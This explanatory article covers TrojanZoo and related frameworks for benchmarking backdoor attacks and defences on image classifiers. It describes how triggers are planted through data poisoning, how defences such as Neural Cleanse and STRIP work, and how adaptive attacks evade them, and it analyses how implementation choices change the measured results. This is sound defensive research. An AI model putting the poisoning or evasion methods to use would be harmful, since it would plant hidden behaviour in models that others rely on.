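# TrojanZoo and shared frameworks for comparing backdoor attacks and defences

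## Backdoor attacks, defences and the case for shared code

A backdoor, also known as a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern or feature chosen by the attacker. The model works normally on all other inputs. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Since 2017 researchers have published many ways to plant backdoors in these models and many ways to find or remove them, but have often tested each with different models, data and measures. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented an open-source platform that runs attacks and defences side by side; the 2022 version includes 8 attacks and 14 defences. TrojanZoo is a shared framework, meaning a common codebase or test service that runs many attacks or defences under one protocol.

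### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), for example, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier. They used a German dataset of 35,288 training images in 43 classes, with each image 32 by 32 pixels. They picked one class at random as the target class, the class to which the attacker wants triggered inputs assigned. They stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on the bottom right corner of some training images, relabelled those images as the target class, and trained the network in the usual way. Because the stamped images all have the same label whatever sign they show, the network learns to rely on the square as well as the ordinary features of the signs.

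The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Wang and colleagues used rates between 10% and 20% across four such tasks. For the traffic signs, the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was 97.40%. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a model trained on unaltered data. That difference is about 40 extra mistakes on the dataset's roughly 12,600 test images, and someone who receives only the backdoored model has no clean model to compare it with.

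Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because test images do not contain the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the stamp-and-relabel method, modelled a customer who accepts a network if it is accurate enough on a private validation set. The paper's backdoored digit classifiers would have passed, because their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. To activate the backdoor, a tester would have to guess the trigger's shape, colour and position. The trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

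A higher poisoning rate generally strengthens the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but an attacker may need to poison very little of the data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, altered 600 of 50,000 images of handwritten digits, a rate of 1.2%, and reached an attack success rate of 99.86% with a clean accuracy of 98.86%.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what the attacker and defender each know and control. Three threat models matter for comparing backdoor methods.

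In a training-data attack, the attacker slips poisoned examples into a dataset, and the victim trains a model on it using settings the victim chooses. The defender then has the poisoned dataset and can search it for those examples.

An attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest company hired to train a customer's model, has many more options. They can choose the learning rate, change the training objective, or set the network's weights by hand. The customer typically has only the finished model and a small set of clean images.

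Some victims download a pre-trained model from a public source and adapt it to a new task by further training, a practice known as transfer learning. The backdoor has to survive that training, which the attacker does not control. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier for American traffic signs and then retrained its last layers on Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those carrying the trigger. TrojanZoo deals with pre-trained models and outsourced training, so it leaves out defences that clean a poisoned training set.

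The same attack can be studied under different threat models. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger framework, classes BadNets as "data poisoning", in which the attacker changes only the data. In the original BadNets work, Gu and colleagues let the attacker control everything, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change the step size and batch size to make training converge. A comparison that runs BadNets as pure data poisoning therefore gives the attacker less power than the original experiments did.

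### The attacks and defences that recur

BadNets, which uses a fixed patch and changed labels, is the usual baseline attack. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes Latent Backdoor, an attack designed for pre-trained models that ties the trigger to the network's internal features instead of to a label. The attacker trains a "teacher" model so that images with the trigger produce the same features at an inner layer as images of a class the teacher does not yet recognise. The backdoor becomes active when a victim adds that class and retrains only the later layers.

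*A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presents Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC), an attack that alternates between adjusting the trigger with the model held fixed and adjusting the model with the trigger held fixed, rather than choosing the trigger in advance. One penalty keeps the change to the image small, and another limits the effect on inputs the attacker is not targeting. Four of the paper's authors later worked on TrojanZoo, which includes IMC among its eight attacks.

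*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaced the patch with a slight, smooth warp of the whole image, and assumed that the attacker controls training. Networks trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts, which made them easy to detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore gave 20% of the training images a different, random warp and left their labels correct, so that the network would respond only to one particular warp. WaNet is not among TrojanZoo's attacks, but researchers still test against it. For example, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which covers backdoor detection in a model that links images and text, uses it with the same proportions.

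On the defenders' side, Neural Cleanse works backwards from the model to a possible trigger. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which sets for each pixel how far the pattern overwrites the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t in turn, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, the loss is small when the model assigns x′ to class t, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. In a backdoored model the target class should need an unusually small mask, because the planted trigger is a shortcut into that class. The anomaly index measures how unusual a mask is: its distance from the median size for all classes, in units of the median absolute deviation (the median of all such distances,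 which Wang and colleagues also rescale by a constant). They treat a class with an index above 2 as infected if its mask is smaller than the median. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean counterparts scored below 2.

STRIP examines inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with many other images and records the model's predictions. The predicted class of a clean image changes from blend to blend, but a trigger tends to dominate the blends and keep the class the same. STRIP flags an image when its predictions vary too little, as measured by their entropy.

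Fine-tuning defends against a backdoor by training the suspect model a little further on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explained that this may fail if the backdoor sits in neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because training on those images gives no reason to change them. Fine-pruning removes the inactive neurons before fine-tuning. On a backdoored speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, and fine-pruning lowered it to 2%. On a face recogniser, though, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate from 100% to zero.

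TrojanZoo sorts defences into four groups, according to whether they act on inputs or on the model and whether they try to detect a problem.

| Group | What the defender does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input reformation | Alters every input so that a trigger may stop working | Shrinking an image and enlarging it again |
| Input filtering | Decides whether an input contains a trigger | STRIP |
| Model sanitisation | Alters the model so that a backdoor may stop working | Fine-pruning |
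| Model inspection | Decides whether a model contains a backdoor | Neural Cleanse |

Filtering methods are input-level detectors and inspection methods are model-level detectors. Reformation and sanitisation are both mitigation, because the defender changes inputs or the model without first establishing that there is a backdoor. Plain fine-tuning would belong with model sanitisation, but it is not one of TrojanZoo's 14 defences. Detectors need to be scored on false alarms and misses, while mitigation needs to be scored on how much it lowers the attack success rate and how much clean accuracy it loses.

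### What was wrong with earlier comparisons

TrojanZoo gave three reasons why published results did not provide a usable comparison. One was narrow testing. Most papers tested a new method against only a few others, so nobody knew, for instance, whether STRIP worked against a newer attack that trains the model to give triggered and clean inputs similar internal features. Most also reported only the attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy, which do not show how much an attacker can improve on one measure by doing worse on the other.

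Another fault was inconsistent settings. Pang and colleagues point out that Latent Backdoor and TrojanNN were originally tested with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, and on different data and networks. Papers also define poisoning rate and success rate differently. For BadNets, Gu and colleagues added stamped copies of some digit images to a training set that still held the originals, while for WaNet, Nguyen and Tran replaced the originals. A poisoning rate of 10% therefore means that one training image in eleven is poisoned under the BadNets procedure, and one in ten under WaNet's. For an attack meant to cause any wrong answer, Liu and colleagues computed the success rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs, which is a different measure from the share of triggered inputs assigned to a target class.

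The remaining fault was that evaluations often assumed an attacker who does not react to the defence. Pang and colleagues cite the papers on STRIP, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse among their examples. This is somewhat unfair to the first two, which both tested adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that take the defence into account. For fine-pruning, Liu and colleagues designed an attacker who removes the inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then puts the removed neurons back as decoys for the defender to prune. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against an attacker trying to manipulate the entropy of the predictions. But in both cases the inventors of the defence also chose the adaptation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a backdoor that survives fine-pruning.

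These problems persisted after TrojanZoo's release. In 2024 Wu and colleagues still attributed unfair comparisons to differing settings and the difficulty of re-implementing earlier methods. Abad, Krček and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on defences in *SoK* (2025) and found that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Shared code is supposed to make results reproducible, but people use that word for at least three different things.

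The most modest aim is that the same code gives the same result when someone runs it again. A shared framework helps by keeping the attack, defence, model, data and scoring together so that others can run them. Even so, training involves chance, and some methods give different results at identical settings. Wu and colleagues left these methods out of BackdoorBench, along with those that have too many settings to tune. This makes their results easier to repeat, but the benchmark cannot show how the excluded methods compare.

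It is harder to show that a new implementation, written from the published description, gives the same result. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), on backdoors in pre-trained image models, uses its own version of Neural Cleanse, with 300 search steps per class, a fixed weight of 0.02 on the size of the mask and an extra term that favours smooth masks. The original, by Wang and colleagues, has no smoothness term in its formula and adjusts the weight during the search so that the candidate trigger keeps working on more than 99% of images. If the newer version misses a backdoor, a reader cannot tell whether the original would have missed it too. A shared implementation removes that doubt from comparisons between papers that use it. But it is also a new implementation, so someone still has to check it against the original, and an error in it would affect every comparison that uses it.

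Finally, a conclusion may not hold under new conditions, such as other data, networks or triggers. Liu and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues applied it to their traffic-sign model and saw performance fall rapidly, whereas in TrojanZoo's tests clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse's search can get stuck and miss a patch, the kind of trigger the method was made for. Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defences on datasets of varying difficulty and found that performance on small, simple datasets did not carry over to realistic ones.

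When two results disagree, the cause may be the implementation or the test conditions, and often both differ. Gao and colleagues reported that STRIP caught more than 99% of triggered inputs overall when allowed to reject 1% of clean ones. Pang and colleagues used their own implementation, with other triggers and models, and allowed it to reject 5% of clean inputs. It caught only 7% of inputs carrying a BadNets trigger, but 99% of those made with IMC. To find out why the BadNets figure is so low, someone would have to run the original STRIP code on TrojanZoo's models and TrojanZoo's version on the original models.

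## How TrojanZoo is built and how a comparison is run in it

Researchers can separate the effect of an implementation from the effect of the test conditions only if they can replace one part of the code and keep the rest. Pang and colleagues divided TrojanZoo into three parts. The attack library takes a clean model and clean images and produces a backdoored model and triggered images. The defence library contains methods that protect a model or screen its inputs. The analysis engine scores each pairing of an attack with a defence and has tools for investigating the result, such as one that compares the neurons that respond to clean images with those that respond to triggered images.

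The TrojanZoo repository contains two packages, `trojanzoo`, which holds abstract classes and utilities, and `trojanvision`, which holds the working code for image classification. An abstract class is a template that lists the operations every attack, for instance, must provide, and each attack then implements them. Pang and colleagues planned to extend the platform to language processing, reinforcement learning and federated learning, but images are still the only kind of data with a working package.

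### The published library and the current one

In the published version of TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues counted 8 attacks, 14 defences, 6 measures of attack performance and 10 of defence performance. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker adjusts besides the model's weights.

| Attack | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| BadNets | Uses a fixed trigger |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | Adds a small network that recognises the trigger and overrides the classifier |
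| TrojanNN | Fixes the trigger's shape and position but tunes its colours to excite chosen neurons |
| Reflection Backdoor | Uses the reflection of another image as the trigger |
| Targeted Backdoor | Places the trigger at random positions in training so that it works anywhere |
| Latent Backdoor | Ties the trigger to the target class's internal features |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Trains against a second network that tries to tell triggered from clean inputs by their internal features |
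| IMC | Optimises the trigger and the model together |

Three of the defences reform inputs. Randomised smoothing averages the predictions for many noisy copies of an image, down-upsampling shrinks the image and then enlarges it, and manifold projection passes it through a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. STRIP and three other defences filter inputs. NEO covers parts of an image to see whether the prediction changes, while activation clustering and spectral signatures look for triggered inputs as a separate group in the model's internal features. The two sanitisation methods are fine-pruning and adversarial retraining, which trains the model to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs.

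The other five defences, including Neural Cleanse, inspect models. DeepInspect and TABOR are similar to Neural Cleanse, but DeepInspect uses a generative network to propose triggers, and TABOR adds further penalties to the search for triggers. NeuronInspect compares heatmaps that show which pixels influenced a prediction. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the model towards one class.

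Pang and colleagues tested all eight attacks but only 12 of the defences. They gave no results for activation clustering or spectral signatures, so a method's inclusion in the library does not mean that anyone has published a result for it there.

The counts have also changed since December 2020, when a manuscript by Pang and colleagues listed 12 attacks and 15 defences. The published version omits one defence, Februus, and four attacks: Dynamic Backdoor, Clean-Label Backdoor, Hidden Trigger Backdoor and Blind Backdoor. In the last three, the victim trains the model and the attacker interferes by supplying poisoned data or altering the training code. Omitting these three fits the published paper's focus on victims who reuse a model that someone else has trained. Citing the manuscript's count of 12 attacks therefore makes the threat model of TrojanZoo's published evaluation seem wider than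 it is.

The current code differs from both papers. TrojanZoo's *dynamic* page documents Input-Aware Dynamic, which is not among the eight published attacks. This attack, by the inventors of WaNet, generates a different trigger for each image. The code also has a template for clean-label attacks, which alter training images but leave their labels correct. Pang and colleagues treated activation clustering as a filter for inputs to a finished model, but the *training_filtering* page now lists it as a way to find poisoned training examples.

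Pang and colleagues have released TrojanZoo on the Python Package Index, where the newest version is 2.0.3. A November 2024 record in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists 1,295 changes to the repository by 13 contributors since May 2020, the latest on 11 August 2024. The software now requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later. Neither existed in February 2022, when Pang and colleagues took their published count, so anyone who installs TrojanZoo today gets different software from that used for the published results. A report of a new comparison should therefore give the version number, or the identifier of the exact change if the user copied the repository directly.

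### The trigger formula and the training objective

Pang and colleagues write a triggered image as x ⊕ r, where x is the clean image and r is the trigger:

x ⊕ r = (1 − m) ⊙ [(1 − α)x + αp(x)] + m ⊙ x

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask m is 0 or 1 at each pixel and marks where the trigger goes. The pattern p(x) gives the trigger's colours, which may be fixed, random or dependent on the image. α, between 0 and 1, sets how the pattern and the image mix inside the trigger area.

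In the formula as printed, α = 0 leaves the image unchanged and α = 1 replaces the original pixels completely, so a larger α makes a stronger trigger. But Pang and colleagues call α the "transparency", and their experiments use it in the opposite sense, with α = 0 for an opaque trigger and most attacks weakening as α rises. They also use the mask m inconsistently. In the formula, m is 1 where the original pixel stays, but elsewhere they write |m| = 3 × 3 for a trigger of nine pixels, which makes sense only if m is 1 on the trigger.

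The code uses α in the same way as the printed formula. TrojanZoo's trigger documentation describes `mark_alpha` as opacity, with a default of 1.0. To recreate an experiment that the paper labels α = 0.8, a user therefore needs to set `mark_alpha` to 0.2.

Suppose a clean pixel has a brightness of 0.4 and the trigger pixel is white, with a brightness of 1. At an opacity of 0.2, the blended pixel has a brightness of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. A user who copies 0.8 from the paper as the opacity gets 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88, which changes the pixel four times as much. The attack would look much stronger than the published one, and the output would not show the mistake. This error is easy to make because many of the paper's attack results use α = 0.8.

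A consistent version of the formula, with m equal to 1 on the trigger and a standing for `mark_alpha`, is:

x ⊕ r = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ [(1 − a)x + a·p(x)]

The attacker then chooses the model's weights θ, and in some attacks the trigger as well, to solve:

minimise over r ∈ R and θ: the average over (x, y) ∈ T of ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ r), t) + λ · ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

Here T is the training set, y is the correct label of image x, and t is the target class. The model's prediction is f_θ(x), and the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the desired label. R is the set of triggers the attacker allows, such as those below a certain size. The first term is small when the model assigns triggered images to the target class, and the second is small when it classifies clean images correctly. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

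Several attacks in the library are variations on this objective. BadNets and TrojanNN fix r before they train θ, IMC adjusts both together, and Latent Backdoor replaces the first term with the distance between the triggered image's internal features and the average features of the target class.

λ also changes meaning within the paper. In the objective, it multiplies the loss on clean images. In a later experiment on ways to combine clean and triggered data, Pang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and apply it to the loss on triggered images. Using 0.01 in the printed objective would give clean images almost no weight in training.

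### A run from clean model to verdict

The three commands in the repository's quick-start guide make up the smallest useful experiment. The first trains a clean ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The guide gives an expected accuracy of 95%, and Pang and colleagues reported 95.37%. A user whose clean model falls well short should find out why before going on, because the attack starts from this model and its accuracy is the baseline for measuring any loss.

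The second command loads the clean model and retrains it with BadNets for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.01. By default, the target class is class 0, the trigger is 3 by 3 pixels and the poisoning rate is 1%. The default trigger is a white square, but the command includes an option that gives it random colours.

TrojanZoo's *attacks* page describes three ways of feeding triggered images to the model. In the default "batch" mode, the program copies a few images from each clean batch, adds the trigger, changes their labels to the target class and appends them to the batch. In "dataset" mode, it builds a set of poisoned images and mixes it with the clean data. In "loss" mode, it puts the trigger on every image in the batch, computes a separate loss for the triggered versions and weights that loss by the poisoning rate, so a rate of 1% does not mean that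 1% of the training examples are poisoned.

In the other two modes, TrojanZoo adds stamped copies and keeps the originals, as Gu and colleagues did. But its code avoids ambiguity by defining the poisoning rate p as a share of the whole enlarged training set, so it adds p / (1 − p) copies per clean image. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a rate of 1%, "dataset" mode adds 505 copies, which make up 1% of the resulting 50,505 images.

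The third command applies Neural Cleanse. It repeats the dataset, model and attack settings of the second command, because TrojanZoo builds the names of its result folders and files from such settings. If the settings differ, the program looks for a different model from the one the user just made. Neural Cleanse then runs its search once for each of the ten classes.

According to TrojanZoo's *model_inspection* page, the current version adjusts the penalty on the mask's size during the search, as Wang and colleagues did in the original method. It multiplies the penalty by 1.5 to raise it, divides it by about 1.84 to lower it, and uses a success threshold of 99%. Pang and colleagues listed the paper's default settings as a single penalty weight of 0.001 and ten passes per class over a tenth of the data.

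Neural Cleanse produces one candidate trigger per class and tests for outliers among them. The user planted the backdoor, so they know its target is class 0. Neural Cleanse succeeds fully only if it flags class 0, rather than another class or none. If it flagged class 7, it would correctly identify the model as backdoored, but a defender who tried to repair class 7 would leave the backdoor in place. Running Neural Cleanse on the clean model from the first step would also show whether it raises false alarms, which the quick-start run cannot reveal.

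A single run is also a small sample. Pang and colleagues made ten backdoored models for each attack in each setting and averaged the results. Neural Cleanse took about 1,800 seconds per model on their graphics card, so testing it on ten models for each of eight attacks would take about 40 hours.

### Which value of a setting takes effect

A command in the quick-start guide names only some of the settings that affect the result. TrojanZoo looks for the rest in several places, and each place in this list overrides those above it:

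1. the default written into the method's code
2. the configuration files that come with the package
3. the user's own configuration files, in their home directory
4. the configuration files of the current project
5. a configuration file named in the command
6. values typed in the command itself

At each level of configuration files, the settings for `trojanvision` override those for `trojanzoo`. According to TrojanZoo's documentation, a file can also give the same setting different values for different datasets. A user who switches from CIFAR-10 to another dataset may therefore change the attack without meaning to.

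A researcher might set the poisoning rate to 5% in the configuration file in their home directory, then months later run the quick-start command for BadNets. The command doesn't specify a poisoning rate, so the run uses 5%. A colleague who runs the same command on another computer gets the package's default. The two would report different results for what looks like the same experiment, and sharing the project folder would not reveal the difference in settings because the configuration file is stored outside it.

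A saved command is therefore not a complete record of a run. The configuration system's `summary()` function by default prints the final settings after merging the files, and a user should store that output with the results, along with any values typed in the command and the software version. TrojanZoo saves nothing unless the command includes `--save`. The quick-start commands for training and for the attack include it, but the one for Neural Cleanse does not.

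For several methods, the defaults in the code now differ from those in the paper. TrojanZoo's *normal* page lists the current values for the attacks in this table, and the page on model inspection lists them for ABS.

| Method and setting | Published paper | Current code |
|---|---|---|
| IMC: step size for the trigger search | 20/255, with projected gradient descent | 0.1, with the Adam optimiser |
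| TrojanNN: target activation of the chosen neurons | 10 | 100 |
| TrojanNN: steps in the trigger search | 20 | 1,000 |
| Latent Backdoor: sample images per class | 1,000 | 100 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor: amplification of the added network's output | 100 | 2 |
| ABS: weight on the trigger's size | 0.1, 10 or 100, depending on the size | 500 |

These are the values at the first level of the list, and the package's configuration files may override them. Only the merged configuration shows what a run used. The documentation can also be wrong about the code. TrojanZoo's *attack_agnostic* page gives 0.02 as the default share of neurons that fine-pruning removes, but the code on the same page sets it to 0.95, the value in the paper. Other defaults have stayed the same, such as the 64 images that STRIP blends with each input and its allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, both listed on the *input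 filtering* page.

### Adding a method

To add an attack, a researcher writes a class that inherits from TrojanZoo's attack template and registers it under a name. They can also add a configuration file with the same name. The commands that run the built-in attacks can then run the new one. Researchers add defences, models and datasets in the same way.

Inheritance makes comparisons more uniform. The general backdoor class handles the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate and the mixing of clean and triggered data, and BadNets is this class under another name. IMC inherits all of it and adds a step that improves the trigger at the start of each training epoch. If the two attacks give different results under the same settings, that step is the likely cause. But a mistake in the general class would affect every attack built on it. The project's to-do list still includes unit tests,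 small automatic checks that would help catch such mistakes.

Fitting a method into a common template can also remove part of it. TrojanZoo's version of Latent Backdoor keeps the original's trigger optimisation and training loss but leaves out the teacher model, the transfer to a new task and the class that the victim adds later. According to the documentation, these were the original paper's main contribution. TrojanZoo's "Latent Backdoor" results are therefore for a BadNets-style attack with a better trigger, and do not test the scenario that Yao and colleagues designed the attack for.

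In other cases the original is unclear. For Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, which the code calls TrojanNet, TrojanZoo's developers list seven conflicts between the inventors' paper and code. For example, the paper describes a four-layer network, but the code has five layers. After consulting the first author, the developers followed the code on four points and the paper on three. Few re-implementations document their choices this well, and even a careful reader can get many details wrong by working from a paper alone.

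### Measures beyond success rate and clean accuracy

Two of TrojanZoo's attack measures record the model's confidence, one for triggered images that it assigns to the target class and the other for the correct class of clean images. Another measures the area under a curve of attack success against lost accuracy, where a smaller area means that the attacker gives up less accuracy for each gain in success. Pang and colleagues rescale each attack's curve to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the area, so it compares the shapes of the attacks' trade-offs, not their strength. The ten defence measures include detection and false-alarm rates, running time and the size of the recovered trigger.

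**Anomaly index.** For class t with score s_t, which in Neural Cleanse is the size of the recovered mask, the formula is:

anomaly index = |s_t − median(s)| / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation. If ten classes have mask sizes of 25, 36, 40, 42, 48, 52, 56, 60, 62 and 68, the median is 50 and the median distance from it is 10. The target class has the mask of size 25, which is 25 below the median, so its index is 25 / 10 = 2.5.

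Pang and colleagues state that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an anomaly. That figure comes from the normal distribution and requires multiplying the MAD by about 1.48, as Wang and colleagues did. The definition in the TrojanZoo paper omits this factor. When the factor is included, the index in the example falls to 1.7 and the detector misses the backdoor. Two anomaly indices are comparable only if both include the factor or both omit it.

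A tester who already knows the trigger measures a model's attack success rate and clean accuracy. The anomaly index indicates whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have reason to suspect the model.

**Mask Jaccard similarity.** This compares the place where a detector finds a trigger with the place where the attacker put it:

similarity = |O(mᵒ) ∩ O(mʳ)| / |O(mᵒ) ∪ O(mʳ)|

Here mᵒ is the original mask, mʳ is the recovered mask, and O(m) is the set of pixels where mask m is not zero. Suppose the attacker's trigger covers 9 pixels, the recovered trigger covers 8, and they share 6. Together the masks cover 11 pixels, so the similarity is 6 / 11 ≈ 0.55. A value of 1 means the masks cover the same pixels, and 0 means they do not overlap.

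The measure shows whether a detector has found the planted trigger or another shortcut to the same class, which the anomaly index cannot do. But it ignores colour and counts a pixel with a mask value of 0.001 the same as one with a value of 1. It is also meaningless for Targeted Backdoor, whose trigger has no fixed position.

**Neuron-separation ratio.** This measures how far clean and triggered images activate different neurons in the layer just before the model's output. Let N_c be the k neurons that respond most strongly to clean images and N_t the k that respond most strongly to triggered ones:

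ratio = 1 − |N_t ∩ N_c| / |N_t ∪ N_c|

If k is 10 and the two sets share 6 neurons, they contain 14 different neurons, and the ratio is 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. Pang and colleagues measured 0.03 for a clean model and between 0.54 and 0.65 for backdoored ones. Two attacks with the same success rate can differ on this measure, and this difference might affect which defences work. Fine-pruning, for example, relies on the backdoor using neurons that clean images leave inactive.

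The ratio depends heavily on k. By default, the current code takes half of the layer's neurons, and two random sets of that size would score about 0.67. With a tenth of the neurons, they would score about 0.95. The function returns the overlap, so the user has to subtract it from 1 to get the paper's ratio.

**Attack rate deduction.** For mitigation, TrojanZoo subtracts the attack success rate after the defence from the rate before it:

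deduction = success rate before − success rate after

A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 12% has a deduction of 83 percentage points. The deduction measures only the change the defence made, whereas a low final rate may just mean that the attack was weak to begin with. But the deduction can mislead when it is reported without the final rate. Falls from 100% to 20% and from 82% to 2% are both deductions of 80 points, although the first leaves an attacker with ten times the chance of success.

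The matching measure of harm to ordinary use is the clean accuracy drop, which TrojanZoo defines in two ways. For an attack, it is the clean model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's. For a defence, it is the backdoored model's accuracy before treatment minus its accuracy afterwards. If a clean model scores 95.4%, its backdoored version 95.0% and the repaired version 93.0%, the attack's drop is 0.4 points and the defence's is 2.0. The user's total loss compared with the clean model is the sum of the two, 2.4 points.

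## How implementation choices change the measured strength of attacks and defences

An attack's success rate depends on many choices that papers often leave unstated. In TrojanZoo's tests on CIFAR-10, the success rate of BadNets ranged from 21.6% to 97.6% as Pang and colleagues changed how they mixed poisoned data with clean data and where they put the trigger's nine pixels. Two research groups with separate code could easily make these choices differently and both report their results as "BadNets".

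### The design of the tests

For each setting, Pang and colleagues tested each of ten backdoored models on 100 clean images and their triggered copies, so a success rate is an average over 1,000 triggered images. If the true rate is about 72%, chance in the choice of images alone could move the result by about 3 percentage points either way. Differences between the ten models add more variation, but the paper gives standard deviations only for the defences.

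Most of the tests used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the same 50 epochs of retraining as the quick-start run. In the tests of trigger size and opacity, Pang and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps to keep the loss of clean accuracy below 3 points, so the attacks may have had different amounts of training. In the December 2020 manuscript, the default split of each dataset is 40% for pre-training, 40% for fine-tuning and 20% for testing. The published version omits this split, although the amount of fine-tuning data probably affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

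The paper was published in June 2022, but most of its figures were already in the 2020 manuscript. These figures are good evidence of how much settings matter, but they cannot show which attack or defence is strongest today.

### Mixing poisoned and clean data

Pang and colleagues compared TrojanZoo's three mixing modes for five attacks, with a mixing coefficient of 0.01 throughout.

| Attack | Dataset mode | Batch mode | Loss mode |
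|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 59.3% | 72.4% | 21.6% |
| TrojanNN | 72.2% | 91.5% | 22.9% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 46.2% | 79.2% | 18.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 99.6% | 100.0% | 33.6% |
| IMC | 92.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |

TrojanNN beats BadNets in every column. But if one group tested TrojanNN in dataset mode and another tested BadNets in batch mode, they would report 72.2% and 72.4% and conclude that tuning the trigger's colours doesn't help. The ranking of Latent Backdoor and IMC even depends on the mode, with Latent Backdoor 7.6 points ahead in dataset mode and 62.9 points behind in loss mode.

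Pang and colleagues suggest that dataset mode does worse than batch mode because random shuffling makes the share of triggered images vary from batch to batch. In batch mode, a triggered image is also in the same batch as its clean original, which should make it easier for the model to learn the trigger, since that is the only difference between them.

Another possible reason is that the model sees the trigger on a far wider variety of images in batch mode. According to TrojanZoo's documentation, this mode picks the images it poisons at random each time. At the default poisoning rate of 1%, it would put the trigger on about 40% of the training images at some point in 50 epochs, compared with 1% in dataset mode. If the code worked this way when Pang and colleagues ran their tests, their comparison does not separate this effect from the ones they describe.

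The explanation given for loss mode is that the coefficient shrinks the updates from triggered images. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.01, those images have an effective learning rate of 0.0001. But if batch mode averages the loss over all images in the usual way, triggered images that make up 1% of a batch also get about 1% of the weight. In that case, the small weight alone cannot explain why BadNets does 50.8 points better in batch mode.

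The modes also imply different threat models. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset cannot control what goes into each batch or change the loss. For that attacker, 59.3% is the most relevant of the three BadNets figures, but TrojanZoo uses batch mode by default.

### The trigger's opacity, shape and size

BadNets had a success rate of 94.5% with an opaque trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, but 72.4% when the trigger's opacity was 20% (α = 0.8 in Pang and colleagues' notation). Most attacks weakened sharply once the opacity fell below 40%. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor reached only 10.3% at 20% opacity, because its added network has to recognise the trigger precisely. Latent Backdoor and IMC stayed at 100%, which Pang and colleagues attribute to Latent Backdoor's use of internal features and IMC's joint optimisation of trigger and model.

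A success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 probably means the backdoor does not work at all. One test image in ten already belongs to the target class, and a model that ignores the trigger will usually assign it to that class. TrojanZoo's failed attacks tend to score about 10% on datasets with ten classes, and Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor scored 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This suggests that Pang and colleagues counted images from the target class. BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack*, a guide for people adding attacks to that framework, tells users to leave these images out.

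The two conventions give different results for the same model. If the model assigns all triggered images from the target class to that class, the rate without them is:

(rate with them − 10) / 0.9

This formula changes 72.4% to 69.3%, 21.6% to 12.9% and 10.3% to 0.3%. The difference is small for a strong attack but large for a weak attack or one weakened by a successful defence.

The trigger's shape had a surprisingly large effect. Pang and colleagues kept the trigger at nine pixels but scattered them randomly over the image instead of arranging them in a square.

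| Attack | Square | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 94.5% |

The results do not fit well with the proposed explanation that free placement gives the attack a larger space in which to optimise. BadNets gained the most, although it fixes its trigger in advance and so has nothing to optimise. IMC, which does optimise its trigger, lost 5.5 points. The experiment shows that position matters but does not establish why. Placement also reverses the ranking of the two attacks, since IMC beats BadNets by 27.6 points with a square trigger but loses by 3.1 with scattered pixels.

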